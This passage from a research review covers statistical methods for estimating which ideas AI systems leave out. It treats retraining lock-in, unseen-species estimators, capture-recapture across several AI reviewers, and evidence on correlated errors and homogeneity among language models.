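Here sₜ(x) is a score, which can be 1 if the idea is in the store and 0 if it isn't. The number η sets how strongly retraining favours high-scoring ideas, and Zₜ rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Each round multiplies the advantage of the stored ideas over the others, so it grows exponentially.

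The second version adds an anchor, which is a fixed distribution B that retraining never changes. B could come from the original model, for example, or from continuing to train on the original data. The rule becomes:

Qₜ₊₁(x) = Qₜ(x)^ρ · B(x)^(1 − ρ) · exp(γ sₜ(x)) / Zₜ

with ρ = 1/(1 + λ) and γ = η/(1 + λ). The number λ sets the strength of the anchor, and λ = 0 gives the first rule again. With an anchor, each round first pulls the probabilities part of the way back towards B and then favours the stored ideas.

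To see the effect, consider a system that can give only two answers about the chatbot test. It says "all the requests were in English" 90 percent of the time, and that idea is already in the store. The other 10 percent of the time it mentions the filter, which it hasn't yet done. It makes one attempt per round, and the verifier makes no mistakes. With η = 0.69, each unanchored retraining doubles the odds of the English answer relative to the filter. The anchored version uses λ = 1 and takes the original 90 and 10 percent as B. As long as the filter hasn't come up, its probability changes like this:

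| | No retraining | Unanchored | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the filter in round 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance in round 2 | 10% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Chance in round 3 | 10% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Chance in round 11 | 10% | 0.01% | 5.3% |
| Probability that it is still missing after 50 rounds | 0.5% | 81% | 6% |
| Probability that it is still missing after 100 rounds | 0.003% | 81% | 0.4% |

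Without an anchor, the system will probably never mention the filter, however long the process continues. The system happened to give the other answer first, and rewarding that answer made the filter less and less likely to appear, even though no one had rejected it. With an anchor, the filter's probability settles at about 5.3 percent, so the system will eventually mention it. Even then, this system would have found the filter sooner without retraining. Developers retrain for other benefits, such as a larger share of valid ideas, which this small example leaves out.

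More generally, Avestimehr and colleagues prove that anchoring keeps the probability of an idea k from falling below B(k)/e^C. If the system starts equal to B, C is η/λ times the largest difference between scores. In the example, C is 0.69, so the filter's probability can't fall below half its original 10 percent. Stronger rewards or a weaker anchor increase C, which lowers this minimum.

NOVA is presented as a stylised theoretical model that doesn't describe in detail how a neural network trains. It also treats discoveries as separate items to find, which leaves out changes such as a new way of framing the whole problem. The mode collapse in Ye and Benton's experiment and the narrower range of solved problems that Ericsson describes resemble this kind of lock-in, but neither shows that lock-in was the cause.

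Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit how many attempts an idea may take. If B gives an idea a probability of one in a million and retraining halves that, the system needs about 1.4 million attempts for an even chance of producing it. Avestimehr and colleagues consider how many attempts it takes to find D different ideas when the probability of the j-th most likely idea is proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1. The number of attempts is proportional to D^α, so with α = 1.5, finding twice as many ideas takes about 2.8 times as many attempts.

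If B(k) is zero, anchoring doesn't help, because the system will never produce the idea unless something else, such as a suggestion from a human expert, extends its range. A developer can estimate how often her system mentions the filter because she knows about it, but she can't do this for a consideration nobody has thought of. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method for unseen items, measures only how varied a single batch is. So she can't confirm that the second condition holds for the ideas she is most worried about missing.

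## How much can repeated sampling of one system reveal?

A team can learn something about missing ideas, without retraining the system, by asking it the same question many times and counting how often each idea comes back. The more often later answers repeat earlier ones, the fewer ideas the system probably has left to add. Such counts can be used to estimate how many kinds of things remain unseen, which statisticians call the unseen-species problem because it was first studied in animals.

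Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story. In the early 1940s a naturalist named Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher found an answer, and Good and Toulmin later improved it into a simple rule that alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

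118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

The species that Corbet caught only once matter most here. He could easily have missed any one of them, so there are probably others like them that he did miss.

### The chance that the next idea is new

Suppose the blood pressure trial's team asks the system 100 separate times for one reason why the conclusion might be wrong. The team sorts the answers and finds 40 distinct ideas. Twenty appear once, ten appear twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 60 answers. Let n be the number of answers, f1 the number of ideas seen once, and f2 the number seen twice.

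The *missing mass* is the probability that the next answer contains an idea that hasn't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate of it is:

missing mass ≈ f1 / n = 20 / 100 = 0.20

To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the 100 answers at random and compare it with the other 99. It has a 20% chance of containing a new idea, because 20 of the 100 answers contain an idea that appears in no other answer. The next answer should have about the same chance of being new relative to all 100. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a proof that using 99 answers instead of 100 causes a bias of at most 1/n for n answers, or one percentage point here.

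Ecologists call the other 80 percent the sample's "coverage", meaning that about 80 percent of the system's further answers would repeat an idea the team already has. Coverage isn't recall, because the missing 20 percent could belong to 20 ideas that each have a 1 percent chance of appearing in an answer or to 2,000 ideas that each have a 0.01 percent chance.

### How many ideas are left

The ecologist Anne Chao's estimator puts a lower bound on the number of unseen ideas, f0:

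f0 ≥ f1² / (2 · f2) = 20² / (2 × 10) = 20

Suppose an idea appears λ times on average in 100 answers. If the answers are independent and the idea is fairly rare, its chances of appearing zero, one and two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. If every idea had the same λ, these chances would give two equations:

f1 / f0 = λ

2 · f2 / f1 = λ

The team knows f1 and f2, so the lower equation gives λ = 1, and the upper one then gives f0 = 20.

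Real ideas differ in how often they come up, so 2 · f2 / f1 estimates the average λ of the ideas seen once, while f1 / f0 is the average λ of the unseen ones. Unseen ideas tend to be rarer, so f1 / f0 is smaller than assumed in the calculation, and f0 is larger than calculated. The team can therefore expect at least about 20 more ideas, or 60 in total, although chance variation in the sample could make this estimate somewhat too high.

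There is no matching upper bound. A thousand more ideas, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on any draw, would add only about ten to the ideas seen once and almost none to those seen twice, so these counts can't rule them out. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that methods for counting every kind have to assume a minimum probability for each. Such a minimum seems hard to justify for research ideas.

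Forecasting what a fixed number of further samples would find doesn't require that assumption, but the forecasts soon become unreliable as that number grows. If Corbet had planned six more years instead of two, Good and Toulmin's rule would have multiplied the number of species caught i times by 3^i. He had caught six species 15 times each, so that term alone would have been about 86 million species. Orlitsky and colleagues shrink the later terms to prevent this. They prove that, given an original sample of size n, their method can forecast reliably over a further sample about log n times as large, up to a constant factor, and that no method can do much better for every possible population. Increasing the original sample from 100 to 10,000 only doubles that multiple.

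### An idea the system never produces

In one version of the trial, every patient finished. In another, fifty patients on the tablet quit, and the team left them out of its average. Suppose the system, which never mentions people who quit, writes the same 100 answers in both cases.

| | Nobody quit | Fifty patients quit |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 40 | 40 |
| Ideas seen once | 20 | 20 |
| Ideas seen twice | 10 | 10 |
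| Estimated chance that the next idea is new | 20% | 20% |
| Estimated number of unseen ideas | at least 20 | at least 20 |
| Decisive considerations that the system will never raise | 0 | 1 |

Ideas that the system has zero probability of generating don't affect any count, no matter how many of them there are. The team could keep sampling until every idea had appeared at least twice and both estimates had fallen to zero. They would be right that the system had no new ideas left to generate, but the quitters would still be missing. Counting repeats can therefore help with ideas that a system missed by chance, but it can't detect a complete systematic omission.

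The same limit applies in software testing, where engineers use these estimates to judge when to stop. A fuzzer is software that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any expose an error. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats those inputs like Corbet's butterflies and sorts them into kinds, for example by the route they take through the code. If no input has exposed an error so far, any input that did would belong to a new kind, so the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the missing mass. For example, if a million inputs include 50 kinds seen only once, that chance is at most about 0.005 percent.

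The bound covers only errors within the fuzzer's search space. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the remaining risk for an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. An attacker with a different tool might reach inputs that the tester's fuzzer never generates. The paper also calls for empirical studies of how accurate the estimators are on different programs and fuzzers. Such studies are easier in software than in research, because a computer can sort the inputs, detect a crash and run for another month to check a forecast.

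### New to the batch or new to the team

A new answer isn't necessarily a discovery, even among ideas that the system can produce. Avestimehr and colleagues, whose model of repeated training we described in the previous section, distinguish two probabilities. Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next answer, valid or not, differs from everything in the current batch. Progress depends on the chance that the next answer is valid and that the team hasn't found it in any earlier batch.

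The estimated missing mass can differ completely from the chance that a system will produce a valid idea that is new to the team. Suppose a system produces 100 different pieces of nonsense. Because each idea appears only once, the estimated missing mass is 100 percent, though the system may have no chance of producing a valid idea. If another system gives the same five sound ideas 20 times each, the estimate is zero, even if all five are new to the team.

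The Good–Turing estimate can still provide a rough ceiling on the chance that another sample from the same system will be a valid new idea. If the team has recorded every valid idea in the batch and the system hasn't changed, that chance can't exceed the missing mass, which Good–Turing estimates. The ceiling no longer applies after retraining, because the probabilities change.

Avestimehr and colleagues also give a more direct estimate by drawing a fresh batch of answers and counting those that are both valid and absent from their records. If 3 out of 100 qualify, the chance that another answer would be valid and new is about 3 percent. Someone has to judge which answers are valid, and Ho and colleagues' results suggest that language models are poorly suited to this.

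### Counting what a model knows

Repeated sampling looks better suited to the weaker standard of completeness relative to the model's knowledge, since the team is sampling the model itself. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) developed KnowSum to estimate how much a model knows but hasn't yet expressed. They ask a model the same question many times, discard answers that outside sources don't confirm, and merge different names for the same item. They then count how often each item appears and apply a smoothed formula of the kind Orlitsky and colleagues analysed. The estimated total is the number of items seen plus the number the formula predicts would appear in 100 times as many further answers.

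Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. In other tasks, they estimated how many medical topics the models could cover when searching for papers or answering questions, and how many different dream jobs or uses for language models they could invent. The results below are a selection.

| Model and task | Items seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
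|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, theorems | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, theorems | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B, all diseases | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all diseases | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, all diseases | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
| Mistral 7B, anatomical diseases only | 489 | 1,723 | 28% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically output only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge, although individual results range from 10 to 100 percent. Some models also ranked differently by estimated knowledge than by the number of items they listed. GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare.

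Li and colleagues tested short-range forecasts by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new items the hidden part contained. The predictions closely matched the true numbers. But the hidden part was at most three times as large as the part they used, while the published totals extrapolate by a factor of 100. Orlitsky and colleagues' guarantee is too weak to be useful at that range.

Some of the estimated totals can't be right. Mistral's total for anatomical diseases, those that affect particular parts of the body, is higher than its total for all diseases. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have higher totals for theorems than for a set of mathematical concepts that includes theorems.

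Li and colleagues chose to look ahead 100 times partly because the estimates stopped rising at about 80. This is weak evidence that the models had run out of items. When the formula's other settings are fixed, its weights approach constant values as the look-ahead range grows, so the estimate would level off even for a model that could keep naming new items forever.

The 100 percent figure for Qwen needs especially careful interpretation. The disease database that Li and colleagues used lists 11,872 diseases, and Llama named more than twice as many as Qwen. Qwen may lack information about the others, or it may have information about many of them but never have listed them in reply to this question. To find out, someone would have to ask Qwen about diseases it hadn't listed.

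The number of items seen and the estimated total also increased with clearer instructions, requests for more items per answer, and settings that made the models' answers more random. None of these changes gave a model new knowledge, so the estimated total measures what the model would eventually say under a particular set of instructions and settings. Greenblatt's standard is also about knowledge a model can use, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name isn't the same as understanding it.

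KnowSum is therefore better at showing that a list is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. If a short-range forecast predicts many more valid items, the team has good reason to keep asking. If it predicts none, the team has everything that question will elicit, but the model may know much more.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) explicitly acknowledge this kind of limit in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They wanted to find the best possible instructions for a model, so they collected short phrases that improve its performance, such as "no filler words" for a task about concise writing. They drew the phrases from three sources, which they call samplers: online search, suggestions from a language model, and instructions from an existing optimisation program. To estimate how many useful phrases remained, they used a version of Chao's estimator adjusted for small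 counts, f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1)). For the blood pressure trial, this version would give about 17 unseen ideas instead of 20.

Spangher and colleagues say their estimates cover what these samplers haven't yet drawn, "not what no sampling process could ever find". Removing some of the samplers hardly changed the quality of the final instructions. The researchers suggest that the samplers may all lead to the same region of possible phrases, or that they may have found nearly everything useful. A team that gets the same ideas from several prompts would likewise be unable to tell which explanation is right.

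### Deciding when two ideas are the same

Corbet could usually tell whether two butterflies belonged to the same species. It is harder to tell whether two research ideas are the same, and small changes in how they are sorted can greatly change the estimates. Suppose a second reader in the trial decides that ten of the ideas seen once are five pairs of rewordings. A third reader keeps those ten separate but thinks that each of five ideas seen twice combines two different points.

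| | Original sorting | Five pairs merged | Five ideas split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| Seen once | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Seen twice | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Missing mass | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Unseen ideas, at least | 20 | 3 | 90 |

The three readers have the same 100 answers and disagree about only a few of them. Yet one would conclude that the search is almost finished, and another that the system has produced only a third of the ideas it can produce.

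Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected a much larger set in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the earlier study whose proposals they later had researchers carry out. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. A small language model turned each idea into a list of numbers, and they counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Only about 200 of the 4,000 remained. New ideas became rarer as the system generated more, and the number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

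The 5 percent figure depends on the 0.8 cut-off, which Si and colleagues chose after looking at pairs of ideas. The standard estimators don't apply directly because the answers were not independent. Each request included the titles of all the earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. Still, a model that repeats itself this much after being told not to has probably produced most of the distinct ideas that procedure can get from it. The figure describes one model from 2024, and a newer model might produce more distinct ideas before levelling off.

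More recent work suggests that counting near-identical texts may miss a broader kind of repetition. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorts ideas by the kind of gap they address and the kind of contribution they make, such as relaxing an assumption or building a measuring instrument. It reports that ideas from language models cover a much narrower range of types than human ideas do, and that too many of them combine or synthesise existing work. The pattern held across model families and scientific fields. A team could therefore collect hundreds of differently worded ideas that are mostly of the same type. Sampling the models wouldn't have revealed the missing types without human ideas for comparison.

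The material a system reads also affects what it suggests. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) describes how to measure this effect. The researchers first generate several ideas with the same model, topic, instructions and papers, so that any differences arise by chance. They then change the papers or the model and compare the results. In the blood pressure trial, a team that always supplied the same ten papers could estimate only how many more ideas the system could still suggest after reading those ten. Different papers might prompt it to mention the patients who quit.

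### Small samples

A hundred answers is more than many researchers collect. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that methods for detecting a model's uncertainty often use only ten. These methods group answers by meaning, for example by putting two together if each implies the other. They treat a wide variety of meanings as a sign that the model is unsure.

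The usual measure of variety came out too low with ten answers. McCabe and colleagues corrected it for meanings missing from the sample, which reduced the average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset they tried. They could not know the true variety, so they measured error against 100 answers from the same model. Their test shows that a small sample can help predict a larger one from the same source, but not whether either sample includes the right answer.

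A very small sample can also break the formulas. One way to turn the Good–Turing estimate into a total number of ideas is kn / (n − f1), where k is the number of distinct ideas seen. For the blood pressure trial this gives 50, compared with Chao's minimum of about 60. If all ten answers in a sample are different, f1 equals n and the formula divides by zero. The team then knows that more ideas remain but can't estimate how many.

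Even the missing mass is uncertain in samples of ordinary size. McCabe and Huang cite a result that implies a typical error of about 8 percentage points with 100 samples, and about 2.5 points with 1,000, for the least favourable populations. Estimating the number of kinds is harder still. They cite a theoretical result that reliably estimating N kinds takes at least N / log N samples. By that rule, ten answers are too few if there are more than about 35 kinds, and a question with 1,000 possible ideas needs at least 145 answers. Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

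### Rare ideas can be the important ones

Missing mass weights each idea by how often the system produces it, which may have little to do with how important the idea is. Li and colleagues' models named famous theorems, such as the Pythagorean theorem, far more often than obscure ones. Similarly, a system asked about a drug trial may repeat standard objections, such as a short follow-up period, and rarely mention a problem that depends on an unusual detail of that trial.

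Suppose the system mentions the patients who quit only once in 1,000 answers. Until that idea appears, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the missing mass, so a team that stops sampling when the missing mass falls below 1 percent could easily stop before seeing it. The team would need about 3,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing the idea.

Spangher and colleagues face a similar problem in estimating how much the unseen phrases would improve their instructions. They assume that how easily a phrase turns up is related to its value. When they tested their forecasts on past searches, the median error was only about 0.02 for the next eight phrases. But they couldn't rule out an unseen phrase with an unusually large effect. Their attempt to model the largest effects directly didn't produce a usable fit.

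A team can partly correct for this by applying Good–Turing only to ideas that would change the conclusion. If 2 of the 20 ideas seen once would change it, about 2 percent of further answers should contain a new idea that would also change it. Because this estimate is based on only two ideas, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent.

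## What do agreement and overlap between several systems show?

A team can ask several AI systems instead of sampling one repeatedly. Suppose three systems from three companies give much the same list of what could be wrong with the blood pressure trial. This agreement doesn't show that the list is nearly complete, even though the three systems produced it separately, because systems that learned from similar text could all leave out the same problem, such as patients who quit the trial.

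Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, study a simpler task than inventing ideas. AI agents search a fixed collection and pass some items to a human expert, who judges only those. Chang and Zhang work out what four kinds of evidence can show about the agents' mistakes: how far the agents agree, how many of their choices the expert accepts, how far their accepted items overlap, and what an audit of the rejected items reveals. The limits they find would remain even with unlimited data.

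### A thousand submissions

In their example, a conference receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers each nominate the papers they consider good enough, and between them they nominate 200. Human experts read those 200 and accept 120. The conference wants to know how many of the other 800 the experts would also have accepted. Recall is:

r = ap / (ap + H)

Here a is the share of the collection that the reviewers nominated (0.2), and p is the precision, the share of those nominations that the experts accepted (0.6). H is the share of the whole collection that the experts would have accepted but never saw. The formula divides ap, the share that is good and was found, by the total share that is good. The conference knows a and p but not H.

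We can't infer p or H from agreement between the reviewers. Suppose all three reviewers judge papers only by how polished the writing is. They would nominate the same papers whether polished papers were mostly good or mostly bad. Chang and Zhang prove that when agents judge items only by shared features such as polish, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Adding more agents of the same kind doesn't help, because the errors from the shared features remain. Before the experts read anything, the nominations are as consistent with a precision of 0 or 100 percent as with 60 percent.

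The experts' decisions determine the precision but not H. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 papers could be acceptable, so recall could be as low as 120/920, or 13 percent, and as high as 100 percent.

### Estimating misses from overlap

The conference can narrow this range by recording who nominated each accepted paper. Of the 120, each reviewer found 30 that the other two missed, each pair found 6 that the third missed, and all three found the remaining 12.

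Capture-recapture estimates how many items were missed from how much independent searches overlap. Ecologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them and catch a second batch, and if few animals in the second batch have marks, the population must be much larger than the first catch. For the conference, consider only the acceptable papers that reviewer 3 didn't nominate:

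| | Reviewer 2 nominated it | Reviewer 2 didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 nominated it | 6 | 30 |
| Reviewer 1 didn't | 30 | x |

The unknown x is the number of acceptable papers that all three reviewers missed. Reviewer 2 found 6 of the 36 papers that reviewer 1 nominated, or one in six. If the two reviewers work independently, reviewer 2 should also have found one in six of the papers that reviewer 1 missed. It found 30 of those, so there should be 180 of them, which leaves 150 that nobody found:

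x = (30 × 30) / 6 = 150

AI reviewers' nominations probably aren't independent. Some papers are easier to recognise as good, so a reviewer is more likely to nominate a paper that another reviewer also nominated. Statisticians call this positive dependence. It means that reviewer 2 found less than a sixth of the papers that reviewer 1 missed. Since it found 30 of them, there are more than 150 that neither reviewer found.

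Chang and Zhang therefore treat 150 misses as a minimum. If the reviewers' finds are independent or positively dependent, recall is at most 120/270, or 44 percent. The conference can also divide the reviewers in other ways and use the highest minimum. For example, comparing reviewer 1 with the other two combined gives a lower minimum of (30 × 66) / 24, or about 83 misses.

### Why ordinary estimates are too optimistic

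Ordinary capture-recapture would estimate 150, because it assumes independence. The direction of the resulting error is well known in public health, where researchers use the method to count people missing from official records. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that positive dependence makes the estimate of the unobserved population too low, and negative dependence makes it too high. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, mention cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records. Both sources are more likely to include severe cases, so they overlap heavily and both miss milder ones.

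Research ideas can have the same problem. Suppose there are 100 sound considerations about a trial. Forty are standard objections, which each of two systems raises with a probability of 90 percent. The other 60 depend on unusual details, and each system raises them with a probability of only 10 percent. On average, the results are:

| | Number of considerations |
|---|---|
| Both systems raise | 33 |
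| Only the first system raises | 9 |
| Only the second system raises | 9 |
| Neither raises, by the ordinary estimate | 2.5 |
| Neither raises, in fact | 49 |

The ordinary estimate of recall is 95 percent, but actual recall is 51 percent. The systems' choices are independent among the easy considerations and among the hard ones. The error comes from combining the two groups, because almost all the overlap comes from the easy considerations.

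Adding another 1,000 considerations that neither system could raise would not change the counts of 33, 9 and 9, or the estimate based on them. Ideas that are invisible to every system don't affect the overlap, and Chang and Zhang note that such ideas are consistent with positive dependence. In the conference example, overlap lowered the maximum recall from 100 to 44 percent but left the minimum at 13 percent. Low overlap can therefore show that much is missing, but high overlap can't rule this out.

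Low overlap can also mislead when the systems specialise. If one system finds every statistical problem in a trial and another finds every medical one, their lists barely overlap even though together they miss nothing. The ordinary formula would then give a very high estimate of the number of omissions. Chang and Zhang advise applying their bound within each specialism.

To correct for dependence between the systems, the team would have to measure it. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French health records, points out that assessing dependence between sources always requires at least one more source. Even with another source, the team still needs assumptions, because it never observes the ideas that every system missed. With three systems there are eight possible combinations of found and missed, and the team can count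 the ideas in only seven. With ten systems it can count 1,023 out of 1,024. Instead of assuming exact independence, Sun and colleagues state a range for how strong the dependence could be and report a range of totals. Chang and Zhang's bound adapts that method.

### A fourth reviewer or an audit

Suppose the conference can pay for 200 more expert readings. It could add a fourth AI reviewer, but Chang and Zhang show that a similar one would find at most 30 new acceptable papers.

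If the reviewers are interchangeable, the fourth should find about as many papers that reviewers 1 and 2 missed as reviewer 3 did, which is 30. These include every paper that only the fourth finds, so it should add at most about 30 new papers. This reasoning resembles the Good–Turing estimate, with whole reviewers in place of single answers. The limit doesn't apply to a new kind of reviewer, which could find papers that the others tend to miss.

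Alternatively, the conference could have experts read a random sample of the 800 papers that nobody nominated. This audit is the only one of the four kinds of evidence that can estimate H without assumptions about the AI reviewers. Blair and Maron did something similar when they sampled documents that the lawyers' searches hadn't returned. Chang and Zhang calculate that 192 papers are enough to estimate H to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. The required number doesn't grow with the number of AI reviewers.

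Suppose experts would accept 36 of those 192. The estimate would then be about 150 acceptable papers among the 800, and the margin of 0.05 is 50 papers either way, so recall is probably between 38 and 55 percent. If the experts accepted only 12, the estimate would be 50 missed papers, with an upper limit of about 100. Because that limit is below the minimum of 150, the conference would have evidence that the reviewers' finds were negatively dependent after all.

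The audit would use nearly the whole budget, but under positive dependence it should also find at least 36 acceptable papers on average. The fourth reviewer could use much less of it, since experts would need to read only its new nominations, but the team still wouldn't know how many papers were missing. If experts haven't read every nominated paper either, a team can randomly sample both the nominated papers and the rest. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives a minimum recall from two such samples.

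### How similar are the mistakes of different models?

How much the team can learn from asking several systems depends on how alike the systems are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions, comparing 349 models on 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time.

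Comparing models with random picking can exaggerate how alike they are, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. A comparison with people is more informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters in earlier work were typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

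There is only weak evidence that choosing models from different developers reduces this similarity. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other differences such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases, and models from the same family did not have distinguishably more similar errors than models from different families.

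*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. The second model helped most when one model often withheld a verdict and the other usually gave one. This pattern comes from only six set-ups, but it suggests choosing models by how much their past errors differ rather than by who made them.

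How the team combines the answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote would be even worse for finding omissions, because it would always exclude a consideration that only one system raises. Chang and Zhang therefore recommend that the expert judge everything that any agent nominates.

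### When every system misses the same thing

A team that pools every idea cares mainly about what all the systems miss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of systems can't reveal how often this happens. Suppose three systems each miss half of all considerations, and knowing what one system missed gives no information about what any other one missed. The correlation between every pair is then zero, but there are several possibilities for all three together:

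| | All three miss | Exactly two miss | Exactly one misses | None miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Shared blind spot | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| No shared blind spot | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

Chen also tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that the models share more blind spots than the pairwise correlations imply. A safety assessment that several AI systems had checked could still contain the kind of unnoticed error that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

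Chen could count these joint failures because mathematics problems have known answers, but in ordinary research the team would never see them. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) illustrates this with a literature review in which people and language models produced nine selections of papers. Of the 316 papers that proved eligible, 84 appeared in all nine selections and seven in only one. Those seven all came from human selections, so every eligible paper that a model selected also appeared in at least one other selection. But reviewers confirmed eligibility only for papers that at least one of the original selections had included, so the study couldn't count eligible papers that they had all rejected.

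### Do different models have the same ideas?

Failing to think of something is different from answering a question wrongly. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a web page. The study collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request typically came from about eight different models.

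*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from the original study and concluded that these figures overstate the convergence. Two answers to the same request resemble each other partly because they share a topic and a format. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but such pairs still had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, the share above 0.8 was two to three times as high, so some convergence remained.

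Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. About 80 percent mentioned a river, but the collection also included dozens of rarer comparisons. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and the original study didn't collect human answers, so it couldn't show that the models were narrower than people.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with answers from people in 13 languages. Answers from a single model were more alike than answers from different people in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. Answers from different models also tended to be more alike than answers from different people. Switching models added some variety, with an average similarity of 0.75 between different models and 0.86 within one model.

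*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures and found that the models tend to express similar meanings in different words and structures. Between 2024 and 2026, the models became more distinct from one another on most of the measures that changed significantly. This trend is mildly encouraging, but differences in wording or structure wouldn't help a team whose systems all leave out the same point.

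### Measurements on research ideas

Two studies from 2026 measured research ideas directly. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) analyzed 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas. The ideas came from five language models and five agent frameworks, which are programs that guide a model through steps such as searching the literature and revising its ideas. Each attempt started from five published papers. The study measured breadth as the average distance in meaning between two ideas in the same area. This distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas overall, 0.570 between ideas from different models and 0.599 for human papers, so using several models closed only part of the gap between AI ideas and human papers. That gap is small, and some of it might reflect the more uniform style of AI-written proposals, but it appeared in 11 of the 12 scientific fields,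 all except mathematics.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* sorts ideas by type, so its comparison depends less on style. The researchers took 11,683 published papers and, for each one, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of earlier work that had probably inspired it. Connecting separate lines of research was the motivation for 12 percent of the human ideas and 47 to 64 percent of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5 percent of the human ideas and 23 to 39 percent of the models'.

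The models were instructed to look for gaps across the papers, which may have contributed to this. Published papers are also a selected group of human ideas. Even so, a team that asked all nine models would have received nine lists that favored the same types of ideas, with proportionally fewer of other types.

The closest test of overlap against an outside reference comes from software. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took copies of 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025. They collected 2,457 bugs that were already present and that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, then asked ten models to find bugs in the old copies. None of the models found more than 20.8 percent of the collected bugs. A panel of AI judges, checked against a human grader, judged 84 percent of the models' other findings to be sound.

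The models reported similar types of bugs. About 19 percent of their findings were local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, compared with 10 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Only 8 percent concerned inputs that the program should have handled but didn't, compared with 18 percent for the maintainers. Even within a single type of bug, repeated runs of one model typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Estimating the number of missing bugs from such runs alone would probably have made the search seem far more complete than it was.

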